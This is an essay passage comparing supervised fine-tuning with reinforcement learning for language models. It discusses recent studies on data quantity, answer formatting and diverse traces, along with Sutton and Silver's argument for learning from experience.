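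*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the amount of data used to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. The usual comparison gives reinforcement learning eight attempts at each problem and fine-tuning one correct answer. On 12 tests of general reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 33.8 before training and 43.8 after reinforcement learning on math. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse.

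The gap nearly closed when Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. When they added about 98,000 wrong attempts, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. Wrong attempts may help because they often contain correct intermediate steps.

Fine-tuning worked best when 90 percent of the data came from a copy of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning and 10 percent came from a larger model. The data therefore contained the results of practice, much like the learning histories in algorithm distillation. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn by imitation what another model learned through practice, but it doesn't show that the same quantity of human-written answers would have worked.

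The scores in these comparisons don't measure reasoning alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test where most questions have ten possible answers, the model fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent, far below chance. The untrained model scored 9.2 percent and the reinforcement-trained one 45.7 percent. The fine-tuned model probably often gave answers in a form the scoring software didn't recognize.

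*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its results. Fine-tuning on one narrow task lowered a model's scores on a set of other tests, while reinforcement learning raised them, apparently because fine-tuning made the model keep to the format of the training answers. Keeping to one format is a weakness, but it's different from failing to learn a general skill. It may also account for much of the fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent in the navigation test, since a model that keeps answering "north" when it should say "left" is wrong even if it knows the way.

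Training on recordings can also affect how much a model later gains from practice. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model were fine-tuned on different selections of worked solutions and then went through the same reinforcement learning. On types of problem that the fine-tuning had not included, the version trained on the more varied selection solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems at least once in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, so starting with a wider range of methods gives it more kinds of answer to reward.

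### How much experience a model needs

In their 2025 essay on the "era of experience", Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates people also inherits their mistakes and can't easily go beyond what people know. They want agents to learn over long periods from the measured consequences of their actions. They also object to rewards from people who judge an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. A rater who has never seen a restaurant's menu may reward a confident false statement about it, so training a model on its own text doesn't help if the rater is guessing too.

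Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen and learn from being surprised. In his view, a model with no goal and no feedback from the world has no standard by which one answer is better than another. Patel objected that imitation can give a model knowledge that it then builds on through practice.

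The padlock and the stock trades clearly support Sutton's point that recordings of informed experts leave a gap that more such recordings don't fill. The evidence also supports Patel's view that starting with recordings is valuable. In the padlock game, learning from random attempts alone was hopeless, and the robot programs in Chen and colleagues' study needed only a small share of their data to come from their own actions. AlphaProof, the theorem prover that Silver and Sutton use as an example of learning from experience, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

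*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning as a common way to train modern reasoning models. Douglas and colleagues point out that training on a model's own outputs is also central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. They suggest this is one reason the method makes models more capable. Sutton's criticism therefore applies most directly to the initial training on human text, and less to a model that has since practiced on problems with a reliable checker.

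The remaining disagreement is largely about tasks without such a checker, and about learning that continues after release. A proof checker can judge millions of attempts quickly, but a new drug or a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and each attempt is expensive. Recordings are most valuable here because practice is slow, but the people recorded often acted on information they never wrote down.
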